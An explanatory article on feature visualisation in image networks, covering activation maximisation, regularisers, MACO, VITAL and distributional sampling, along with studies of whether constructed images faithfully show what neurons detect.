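### Following the gradient

The constructive search is known as **activation maximisation**, and its plain form is short.

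1. Start from random noise or a blank image.
2. Run the network forward to get f(x).
3. Use backpropagation to find the gradient of f with respect to the pixels.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image: x ← x + ε·∂f/∂x.
5. Repeat until f stops rising, or for a fixed number of steps.

On the four-pixel network, suppose the search starts from (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4) with ε = 0.1. While a + b is below 1, the gradient is (2, 2, 1, 0), so each step adds 0.2 to a and b and 0.1 to c. After two steps the image is (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4). Because a + b now exceeds 1, the gradient becomes (0, 0, 1, 0) and only c continues to rise. The search ends at (0.6, 0.6, 1, 0.4) with a score of 3.

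If it starts from (0.7, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9) instead, it ends at (0.9, 0.3, 1, 0.9), also with a score of 3. Every image with a + b ≥ 1 and c = 1 reaches the maximum, whatever d is, so there is no single most exciting image. The value of d in the result is the one it had at the starting point.

Erhan and colleagues introduced the method with one restriction, that the image must have a fixed norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values):

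x* = argmax f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Without a limit on the image's norm, even a first-layer neuron has no maximally exciting image. Its input is a weighted sum w·x, so doubling the contrast of a good image doubles the activation. With the norm fixed at ρ, the best image is ρw/‖w‖, which is the neuron's filter displayed as an image. For deeper neurons, the search started from random pixels, followed the gradient, and rescaled the image after each step to the average norm of the training images.

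They worked with small networks without convolution, trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on 12 by 12 patches of natural images. To their surprise, nine random starts mostly led to roughly the same pattern. They also tested each neuron's best pattern on the other neurons and found that it mostly excited the neuron it was made for. But with patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer led to a single pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked only because their images were so simple.

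Simonyan and colleagues applied it to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with a class score as the target and a penalty in place of the fixed norm:

I* = argmax S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

The average training image had been subtracted from every input during training, so each visualisation started from an image of zeros, and the average was added back at the end. The results were recognisable, but a single image tended to combine several aspects of a class's appearance.

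When they maximised the softmax probability instead of the score, the pictures were less clear, as one would expect if the search was mostly lowering the other classes' scores. Olah and colleagues had the same experience but mention another possible reason, that the softmax is harder to optimise. The gradient of the probability is

∂P_c/∂x = P_c · (∂S_c/∂x − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂x)

For a blank image and 1,000 equally likely classes, P_c is 0.001, so the first steps are tiny. The sum inside the brackets pushes other classes down. Olah and colleagues tried an equivalent objective that is easier to optimise and found it no better, which favours the original explanation.

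Although the score is the right target for finding what excites an output, the probability is better for finding what sets a class apart. Nguyen and colleagues observe that an image made to raise the score for "hartebeest", an antelope, is likely to raise the score for "impala" as well, perhaps by even more.

### Why the plain search gives noise

Without a penalty, the method usually produces images that are unrecognisable to people when it is applied to a large network. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the search starts from noise and maximises the "bell pepper" output of a version of AlexNet. The network classifies the final image as a bell pepper, but it still looks like noise to a person.

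One reason is the number of pixels. If every entry of the gradient is only 0.01 in size, then changing each of the 150,528 input numbers by 0.01 in the direction that increases f raises f by about 15. Drawing a pepper would require many pixels to change together in a particular arrangement, and the method does not favour that over thousands of unrelated small changes.

The noise also has a fine, regular texture, which Olah and colleagues trace partly to strides and pooling. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall under two placements, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall under one. If all the weights are equal, the gradient is twice as large at every other pixel, and repeatedly adding it to the image creates an alternating pattern. In two dimensions, the pattern is a checkerboard. Olah and colleagues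 say they do not fully understand these patterns.

The noise is a valid answer to the question as stated, since it does excite the neuron. It may even contain something the network uses on real photographs. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* cites evidence that high-frequency patterns people cannot recognise can help networks generalise well. The remedies therefore change the question as well as cleaning up the picture. Each one restricts the search to a certain kind of image, which the researcher chooses.

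### Penalties and small movements

Many remedies subtract a penalty R(x) that is large for unnatural images:

x* = argmax f(x) − λR(x)

Simonyan and colleagues penalise the sum of squared pixel values, on the assumption that extreme values are unlikely. In the four-pixel network, darkening d does not reduce the neuron's activation, so d becomes 0. Among the pairs with a + b = 1, (0.5, 0.5) has the smallest sum of squares, 0.5, compared with 1 for (1, 0). For any λ between 0 and 0.5, the only optimal image is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0).

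The network gives this image and (1, 0, 1, 1) the same score. The penalty makes d dark and a and b half-bright. If a and b stand for a dog's ears, the picture shows a dog with two faint ears, which may not resemble any image in the collection. A larger λ also starts to hide real evidence. At λ = 1, the best value of c falls to 0.5, although a brighter c would still raise the score.

**Total variation**, the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, is based on the assumption that natural images are mostly smooth. It does not distinguish edges from specks. The edge (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) has one jump of 0.8, and the speck (0.5, 0.9, 0.5) has two of 0.4, so they receive the same penalty. Blurring the image slightly after every step has a similar effect and a similar drawback. A bilateral filter, which blurs but preserves strong edges, helps somewhat.

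*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such measures to get clearer pictures. These measures are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) applies the squared-pixel penalty, total variation and random transformations to features found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

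Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image a little before each step. A genuine pattern should still excite the neuron after a small movement, but a checkerboard that depends on the exact position of the pixel grid will not. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

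All of these act on small neighbourhoods, and none of them ensures that the whole image makes sense. The search for a bell pepper may produce patches of shiny green skin scattered over the picture. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The network may have learned only the skin and not the shape of a pepper, or it may be easier for the search to add another patch of skin than to assemble one large object. We cannot tell from the picture alone which is true.

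### Searching among waves

Olah and colleagues' other remedy changes the coordinates of the search. Any image is a sum of waves, with low frequencies forming broad shapes and high frequencies adding fine detail. Their program adjusts the coefficients of these waves, scaling them so that the low-frequency ones change faster. It also separates colours that usually vary together.

Each wave's coefficient in the image is w·z, where w is a fixed scale and z is the number the program adjusts. If g is the gradient with respect to this coefficient, a gradient step with step size ε changes z by ε·w·g, and so changes the coefficient by ε·w²·g. For the same g, the coefficient of a low-frequency wave with w = 1 changes 100 times as much as that of a high-frequency wave with w = 0.1.

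This changes the route the search takes, and so where it has got to when it stops, but unlike a penalty it does not change which image has the highest activation. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether it only speeds up the search or also leads it to different peaks. The pictures kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the search had not converged. On the other hand, with the other remedies switched off, it did seem to reduce high-frequency patterns. If the benefit depends on stopping early, the published picture comes from a search that had not reached the maximum, and a longer search could bring the noise back.

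Something like this does happen in deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the Fourier method to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer. On average, the images had much more energy in the high frequencies than real photographs. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

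Their method, **MACO**, imposes a strict rule. Each wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which fixes where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

φ* = argmax f(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. In a row of four neighbouring pixels, for instance, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have the same magnitudes and differ only in phase, so MACO could move the bright pixel but could not add a second one. The choice draws on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly from phase. With the magnitudes fixed, there is no λ to tune, and Fel and colleagues needed only two transformations, random crops and added noise.

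For all three networks compared, MACO's images were closer to real photographs of the class than the Fourier method's were, as measured in the network's intermediate layers. Other classifiers also recognised MACO's images more often. When the images were made from a ResNetV2 network, six other networks assigned MACO's to the intended class 82 to 97% of the time, compared with 20 to 64% for the Fourier method's.

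However, more natural images do not excite the network more. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's random crops and then its noise as well, the images' class score rose from 5.05 to 8.18 and then to 11.7, while the images moved further from real photographs. They acknowledge that an informative picture may sometimes have to depart from the natural spectrum, for example to expose a spurious feature that the network relies on. The rule also prevents MACO from producing an image covered with identical stripes, even if that were the image a neuron responds to best, because nearly all of its energy is in a few frequencies.

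### Letting a generator draw the image

A stronger restriction is to allow only images that another network can draw. Nguyen and his co-authors trained a generator G that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, the code h, into a realistic image. They then searched over codes instead of pixels:

h* = argmax f(G(h)) − R(h)

The gradient now passes back through the network under study and then through the generator. A small change to the code alters many pixels together, so objects come out whole and colours look natural. The method relies on the generator being able to produce whatever the neuron responds to.

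The results were much more realistic, but they resembled the nine real images that excited each neuron most. It is also hard to tell whether a detail came from the network under study or from the generator. For example, the generator would put a stalk on a pepper whether or not the classifier responds to stalks. Fel and colleagues avoided generators for this reason.

Newer versions use diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in stages. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, avoid the repeated gradient steps. They train an autoencoder so that the codes of images that raise a target's activation cluster around one centre and the codes of images that lower it cluster around another. To make an exciting image, they move an existing image's code towards the first centre and use a diffusion model to generate an image from the result.

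They tested this on brain scans as well as artificial networks. When the aim was to lower activity, the predicted response fell in all seven brain regions in their main comparison, whereas an earlier method raised it in four of them. When the aim was to raise activity, each method did better in three regions and the two tied in one. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the technique to diffusion models themselves. It looks for images that excite a feature inside the model, starting from a picture generated with that feature turned up instead of from noise.

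### Matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) looks for a new image that produces activations similar to those of a set of reference images in several layers, instead of maximising the activation. The references for a class are 50 of its training photographs. For a neuron inside the network, they are the 50 patches that excite it most, each from a different photograph.

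For each channel, VITAL compares sorted lists of activations. Suppose the new image gives a channel the values (0.2, 3.0, 0.1, 2.8) at four positions, and the average sorted values for the reference images are (0, 0.1, 0.3, 2.5). VITAL matches each value to the reference value of the same rank, which gives the targets (0.1, 2.5, 0, 0.3). The mean squared difference between the values and their targets is 1.63, and nearly all of it comes from the 2.8, whose target is 0.3. The references have one strong response and the new image has two, so the search removes one of them. Plain activation maximisation doesn't have this constraint, and tends to repeat a pattern that excites the neuron.

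The comparison ignores position, so the strong response can occur anywhere in the image. This allows a new composition instead of a copy of a photograph, but it may also explain why some of the resulting images, such as one of a Persian cat, have an unrealistic structure.

Matching activations can also copy things that do not matter to the neuron. Suppose the four-pixel network also has a hidden neuron h₄ = ReLU(d), whose weight in the score S is 0 because it serves another class. Pixel d is bright in the collection's three best images, so h₄ is active, and an image that matches their activations will have a bright d too. For neurons inside a network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the target, estimated with layer-wise relevance propagation. The relevance of h₄ to S is 0, so d no longer affects the match.

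In the comparison with MACO, Görgün and colleagues made images for the ImageNet classes and checked whether the original network classified them correctly. They also classified the images with CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions.

| Network | Original network correct: MACO | VITAL | CLIP correct: MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.4% | 99.9% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
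| ConvNeXt | 66.1% | 99.97% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 9.2% | 99.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3% | 99.8% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9% | 89.6% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

MACO's figures can be low even though it maximised the score in question, because raising one score can raise others more, as with the hartebeest and the impala. ResNet50 classified MACO's image for "Maltese dog" as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" in second place. The results also seem to depend heavily on the settings. Fel and colleagues had found that other networks recognised most of the images MACO made from a related network, and Görgün and colleagues' own figure of 29.4% fell to 2.1% when they made the images at a higher resolution.

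VITAL does better on these measures partly because it works from photographs of the class. A copy of one of those photographs would score just as well but show nothing about the network. A fairer test is how strongly the images excite neurons inside the network. For 90 neurons of ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared the activations from synthesised images with those from the 50 real images that excite each neuron most. On a scale where 0 means equally strong activation, VITAL's images scored 0.16, the Fourier method's −0.81 and MACO's −0.97.

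Two methods meant to find the image that most excites a neuron did worse than a dataset search, because their images excited the neuron less than existing photographs did. The restrictions that keep noise out of the images had apparently also ruled out the ones that excite the neuron most.

VITAL did better, but it doesn't show which image excites a neuron most either. It shows what the network's representations of images that already excite the neuron have in common, so it is closer to a summary of a dataset search. It can't reveal a pattern that excites the neuron but is missing from the reference images, and finding such patterns was a major reason for constructing images. Relevance weighting restores some of the focus on causes, but with it the image for "agaric", a mushroom, showed the cap and the colour of the spores without the stem. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off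 between a picture people can understand and one that is faithful to the network, and by default they leave the weighting out for classes.

### A distribution instead of one best image

All these methods except VITAL look for a single extreme, which can be unlike anything typical. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applied gradient ascent to a model that predicts brain activity. For a face-selective region, the predicted response to the resulting images was about four times the predicted response to a natural photograph of a face.

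*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that maximising f(x) − λR(x) is the wrong aim. Doing so is the same as finding the single most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(f(x) − λR(x)), and in high dimensions the most probable point can be very unrepresentative. If 150,528 pixel values are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable image is zero everywhere, but almost every image drawn from the distribution has a norm close to 388 and is far from uniform.

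They propose to describe a feature by how it changes the distribution of natural images. Let p be that distribution and s(x) the feature's activation. Among all distributions q with an average activation of at least m, they choose the one closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) over images drawn from q. The solution is

q(x) = p(x)·exp(β·s(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β depends on m. At β = 0 this is just the distribution of natural images, and as β grows the most exciting images take over.

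The usual alternative is a hard threshold, which keeps only images with an activation above a cut-off. The table shows the results of both methods for the four-image collection, where S is the activation and each image is equally likely at the start.

| Image | S | Cut-off 2.75 | Cut-off 2.85 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0, 0.9, 0.9) | 2.9 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
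| (0, 1, 0.8, 1) | 2.8 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.003 |

Raising the cut-off by 0.1 removes the third image, which is the only evidence that b does not require a. With exponential weights, a small change in β shifts the proportions only slightly.

Zhou and colleagues also object to thresholds because most of the images above one are only just above it. If the number of images halves with each extra unit of activation s, half of the images above any cut-off lie within one unit of it. Weighting them by exp(0.5·s) reduces that share to about 18%. This objection applies to images drawn at random from above a cut-off. Someone who prints only the top few has the opposite problem and sees only extremes.

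Zhou and colleagues draw images from q by using a diffusion model as a stand-in for p. At each denoising step, their program estimates what the finished image will look like, finds the gradient of the feature's activation on that estimate and nudges the image in that direction. An earlier sampler, described by Nguyen and colleagues, adds at each step a gradient that excites the neuron, a gradient towards natural images and some random noise. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues also tried sampling from a network that could generate images, by fixing one neuron at 1 and drawing many inputs. Those samples looked like whole digits, while activation maximisation produced something more like parts of digits.

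Zhou and colleagues tested their method on a large convolutional network from the DINOv3 family. They studied features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons, and tuned the competing methods to reach similar activations. For 100 randomly chosen features, the average activations were 16.2 for their method, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce images that excite the feature. On QualiCLIP, an automatic rating of image quality, their method scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On NRQM, a second rating, their method and DiffExplainer both scored about 6.8, and MACO scored 4.5. Raters also found the common theme clearer in the images from the new method.

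These ratings measure whether the images look good, which gives a diffusion model an obvious advantage. The images for one feature at different activation strengths are more informative. At low activations, they showed green surfaces and white lines like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared and the surroundings varied more. Activation maximisation or a search for the top few photographs would have shown only the ball.

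Sampling took 96 seconds per image, MACO took 48, and a search through all of ImageNet took 4,252. However, a single pass through a dataset can record the activations of every feature at once.

The new method still makes images less natural as it increases activation. When Zhou and colleagues raised one feature's average activation from 6.2 to 16.2, a measure of distance from the diffusion model's ordinary output rose from 30 to 65. The program also differs slightly from the formula because it switches off the nudge whenever the activation passes a preset cap.

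The result also depends on the diffusion model. When Zhou and colleagues used one trained only on faces, the QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They accept that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network. Fel and colleagues had much the same reservation about MACO.

Reweighting also doesn't separate what excites the neuron from what merely appears alongside it. In the four-image collection, images with d bright make up 75% of the images before weighting and 88% of the total weight at β = 1, because the exciting images happen to have d bright. No value of β will produce an image with c bright and d dark, since the collection contains none.

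## Whether the most exciting image shows what a neuron detects

People who construct an exciting image usually want to learn about the neuron. If the search ends in a picture of curved lines, they tend to conclude that the neuron detects curves. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The optimiser has found an image at or near the neuron's maximum.
2. The network processes this image in much the same way as it processes photographs.
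3. The neuron's behaviour near its maximum is a guide to its behaviour at ordinary activations.

A neuron can respond most strongly to an image of an object and still be a poor detector of that object. A good detector has a high hit rate (it usually responds when the object is present) and a low false-alarm rate (it rarely responds when the object is absent), and a single exciting image shows neither. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of selectivity on a large set of AlexNet's neurons and found that the measures disagreed. Even units that network dissection labels as object detectors had low hit rates and high false-alarm rates, and Gale and colleagues concluded that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

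### The argument from causes

The best reason to trust a constructed image is that the search changes pixels to raise the activation. *Feature Visualization* illustrates this with InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The photographs that most excite one channel suggest that it detects baseballs, while the constructed image suggests stripes. Another channel could detect either animal faces or snouts. Faces nearly always appear with snouts in photographs, but the search can draw one without the other.

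Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue in *Zoom In* that the image establishes a causal link between what it shows and the neuron's firing, because the search added everything in it to make the neuron fire more.

That is not quite true of the four-pixel network, whose score is S = 2·min(1, a + b) + c. The score doesn't depend on pixel d, so d keeps its starting value, or goes dark under a penalty. Repeating the search without a penalty from several starting points would help, since d would vary from run to run while c would always end at 1.

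The levelling-off in the formula is harder to deal with. The search starts from a dark image, where brightening a raises the score. But in the image we want to explain, (1, 1, 0.5, 0), a small change to a, such as dimming it to 0.5, has no effect because a + b is still above 1.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, propose a practical test of the claim that an exciting image shows what causes a neuron to activate. If it does, someone who has studied the image should be able to predict which of two changes to a photograph will lower the activation more. Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that the constraints researchers add to make the image legible may affect how faithfully it shows the causes.

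An image can also contain a feature that excites a neuron without showing whether the neuron needs it. For one channel of InceptionV1, a single constructed image showed two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The researchers then made several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one that excited the channel showed a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. However, *Feature Visualization* warns that rewarding differences can also add unrelated things to the images, such as eyes.

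### How near the maximum the search gets

Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, and nobody can check every possible image for a higher one. But researchers can compare the constructed image with the photographs that excite the neuron most. If a photograph excites the neuron more than the constructed image does, the search has not found the maximum.

Such comparisons have given conflicting results. In Görgün and colleagues' comparison on ResNet50, images made by the Fourier method and MACO produced weaker activations than the strongest real patches. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that constructed images produced much stronger activations than photographs in the same type of network. In a version trained to resist adversarial changes, the gap was smaller, and some units responded slightly more to a photograph. The outcome probably depends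 on the layer and the settings, so it would help if researchers reported the activation of each constructed image next to that of the best photograph.

Geirhos and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the stopping point. For the six pictures in one figure, they stopped after 6, 32 or 512 steps, depending on what looked best.

One reply is that the inference doesn't need the exact maximum, because an image that falls short of it still contains things that raise the activation. Giving the search more freedom to reach the maximum also makes it less safe to assume that the network treats the result like a photograph. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a spectrum from weak to strong constraints. Weak constraints avoid misleading correlations but produce images that have less to do with how the network behaves on real pictures, while strong constraints make the images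 realistic but let the correlations back in.

### A test of whether the network treats the image like a photograph

Geirhos and colleagues tested this assumption on neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, where each neuron stands for a known class. If an image made for a "cat" neuron shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For example, both might show paws and so activate a neuron that responds to paws.

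They compared activations using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks a layer's activations separately for each of two images and then correlates the ranks. The result is 1 if the neurons come in the same order for both images, around 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For example, if four neurons have the activations (0.1, 2.0, 0.5, 0.9) for one image and (0.3, 9.0, 0.4, 1.2) for another, the ranks are 1, 4, 2 and 3 in both cases, so the correlation is 1 even though the values differ.

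Any two images have something in common, so a raw correlation is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore rescaled it in each layer:

similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the average correlation between photographs of a class and visualisations of that class, r_same is the average between photographs of the same class, and r_diff the average between photographs of different classes. The similarity is 1 when the visualisations resemble photographs of the class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 when the visualisations resemble them only as much as photographs of other classes do. If r_same were 0.30, r_diff 0.20 and r_vis 0.22, the similarity would be 0.2.

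The test covered ten randomly chosen classes, with ten visualisations of each. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that visualisations of a cat had about as much in common with photographs of cats as photographs of flowers or pizzas did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures, cosine similarity and ordinary correlation, gave the same result. The scale is unstable where r_same and r_diff are nearly equal, so the researchers left out a few layers where the two values differed by less than 0.01.

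The late rise probably occurs because the search maximises the value of one neuron in the last layer. That value is a weighted sum of the activations just below, so those activations have to favour the right class. Further down, many different combinations of activations can lead to the same result, and nothing in the objective favours the ones that photographs produce. The visualisation can therefore activate the cat neuron through earlier-layer activations that differ from those a photograph of a cat produces.

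Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in its edges and colours. They are more concerned about the middle layers, which *Feature Visualization* describes as responding to parts of objects. A good picture of a cat should share those parts with a photograph of one.

Ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain why the visualisations did badly on this test. The researchers computed new baselines from two other collections of photographs, one with the same classes as ImageNet and one with none of them. In both, photographs of the same class still resembled one another much more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. However, these baselines compare photographs with photographs. Comparing photographs of cats with drawings of cats would be more informative. If the drawings also scored near 0 in the middle layers, a low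 score would be less worrying, since a drawing of a cat does show a cat.

The result also comes from one network and one way of making images. The problem may be smaller with MACO, whose images stay closer to photographs in the intermediate layers, and for neurons near the input, because the routes to them have fewer layers in which to differ.

An image could pass the test and still mislead. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a neuron responds to the grass. A lifelike picture of a cow on grass would pass, but a viewer could wrongly conclude that the neuron detects cows. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its accuracy hardly changes.

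### From the maximum to ordinary activations

Even if the search finds the exact maximum and the network processes the image normally, the image shows only what activates the neuron most strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues note that a function's extremes are generally not enough to describe it. Geirhos and colleagues proved a theorem about how little we can learn from the extremes.

In the theorem, the viewer gets the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest activation, and both values. The viewer may then use any rule to predict the activation f(x) for a new image x. The theorem covers three kinds of prediction: giving the exact value, coming within a set margin of it, and saying only whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

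Take images with a single pixel x, between 0 for black and 1 for white, and two neurons:

f₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 2x − ReLU(2x − 1)

| Pixel x | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons have a minimum of 0 at black and a maximum of 1 at white, so the viewer can get the same two images for both. But f₁ does not respond to mid-grey at all, and f₂ responds to it as strongly as it can. Whatever the viewer predicts for mid-grey will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the neurons. Even the question of whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum has opposite answers. (Each function has a flat stretch, so other pixel values share its minimum or maximum. Tilting the flat stretches very slightly would remove these ties and barely change the argument.)

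A viewer who knew only that activations run from 0 to 1 could do just as well by always guessing 0.5. The theorem generalises this to any neuron and any rule for guessing activations. There is always another possible neuron with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong somewhere by at least half the range. This holds for neural networks, including trained ones, even if the viewer knows that the function consists of straight pieces or that it only ever rises.

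The error disappears completely only for very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line in one variable, which two points determine. For convex functions, which never rise above the straight line between any two of their points, the guaranteed error is a quarter of the range instead of half.

Knowing how steep the function can be also helps. If f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and its slope never exceeds 1, then f(x) = x. If the slope can be up to 1.2, f(0.5) must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If the slope can be up to 2, f₁ and f₂ are both possible.

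Even when a neuron computes a weighted sum of pixels, its most exciting image may not show what it detects. For two pixels, p and q, with values from 0 to 1, the functions p and 1 − q can both have their minimum at (0, 1) and their maximum at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. Constraining the search can make an image less faithful, but it can also make it more informative. In Erhan and colleagues' method, which fixes the image's norm and leaves pixel values otherwise unrestricted, the best image for a weighted sum is a scaled copy of its weights.

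The theorem describes the worst case. It shows that a viewer who reads one neuron correctly would misread some other possible neuron, but not how often training produces such neurons. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, but they leave open how likely this is.

The theorem also covers errors on every possible image, including noise, so a rule that works for every photograph but fails on one patch of static is still a failure. People can therefore do better than chance at predicting activations from these images without contradicting the theorem.

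Looking only at the few photographs that excite a neuron most isn't enough to show what it detects, because two neurons can share the same top five and respond differently to every other image. Photographs that excite the neuron moderately are more useful for this.

### Images that excite more than a photograph does

Using the image that most excites a neuron to infer what ordinarily activates it seems riskiest when that image is constructed and produces a far stronger response than any photograph does. Bladon and Bent's images for brain regions are a useful example because neuroscientists already know roughly what those regions respond to. Bladon and Bent used TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain activity from video, to search for still images that raised the predicted activity of one region compared with the rest of the cortex.

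For the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, the model predicted these responses:

| Image | Predicted response |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The fourfold difference between the last two rows is based on a single photograph, and the numbers are a model's predictions, not measurements from a brain.

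All five runs for this region produced facial features, such as eyes, noses and jaws, so someone who knew nothing about the region might well have guessed "faces". But the image with the highest response was not clearly the most face-like. Bladon and Bent recommend looking at several images to choose a representative one, rather than taking the one with the highest activation. When they allowed colour, the response was almost the same, at 0.343, but a fine tinted texture covered the face.

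It would have been harder to guess what two other regions respond to. The middle temporal area responds to motion, which a still image cannot contain. The search produced sharp radial or diagonal streaks, which look like frozen motion to someone who already knows what the area responds to. The parahippocampal place area responds to scenes and buildings, but its images showed parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent declined to interpret as places. The lines may have appeared because the model's version of the region responds differently from the real one.

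### Checking the pictures of curve detectors

An image can produce an unnaturally strong response and still show what a neuron detects. Some channels of InceptionV1 respond extremely strongly to simple drawings of curves, and there is good evidence that they detect curves in photographs too.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten such channels in the layer mixed3b. The images constructed for each channel show curves at a particular angle, even when the objective rewards differences between the images. The researchers then looked for evidence that did not depend on the optimiser.

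They first took photographs from across the activation range of one channel, number 379. It is active in only 11% of cases, and strong activations are very rare. The images that excited it most contained curves like those in the visualisation. Weaker activations came from curves that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Before the ReLU, values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative values came from curves at a very different angle. So this channel's response does fall off gradually from its peak, as the inference requires.

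Nick Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Activation separated the differently labelled images well. But because strong activations are so rare, the channel seems to respond weakly or not at all to most of the images that count as curves. The researchers attribute this partly to labelling errors and partly to the rarity of clear curves.

They also estimated how much each kind of image contributes to the channel's total activation, counting one activation of 100 as much as 100 activations of 1. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The researchers attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves that the labeller missed. They may be right, since visualising which neurons in the layer below had contributed revealed faint curves in many of these images. A precision–recall curve would have shown how many curves the channel misses,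 but they didn't give one because labelling errors would have dominated it. We therefore don't know how good a detector the channel is by the standard that Gale and colleagues use.

Next, they rotated photographs that excited one of the channels. That channel's response gradually fell, while the response of the channel for the neighbouring angle rose. Together, the channels cover nearly the full circle of angles.

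Cammarata and colleagues also drew their own test images, varying the angle and curvature of simple curves. The curves that excited the channels most had an angle and curvature similar to those in the visualisation, and produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour made little difference. Sharp corners excited the channels less than rounder ones. Drawing test images is a common method in neuroscience, and *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* applies it to AlexNet, using 362 shapes from earlier research on the brain.

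The drawings also revealed that barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness the visualisations had not shown.

The weights provide more direct evidence of how the network processes curves. Each channel in mixed3b receives input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights from earlier detectors with a similar angle form a curve. The later channel therefore adds up evidence for short arcs all along the curve. The weights from earlier detectors for curves facing the other way are negative in the same places.

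In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this account to set the weights of a small network by hand. Its curve detectors responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of sizes and angles. The account therefore explains most of the channels' behaviour on drawn curves. It leaves many smaller weights unexplained, and Olah and colleagues accept that some rare, different kind of image might also excite the channels.

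The visualisations show short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. These lines seem to excite the channels slightly, and it is still unclear why. It may be because wheels have spokes and clock faces have marks around the rim, or it may be a side effect of how the network builds curve detectors from simpler neurons. The visualisations can show that the lines raise the activation, but not whether responding to them is useful to the network.

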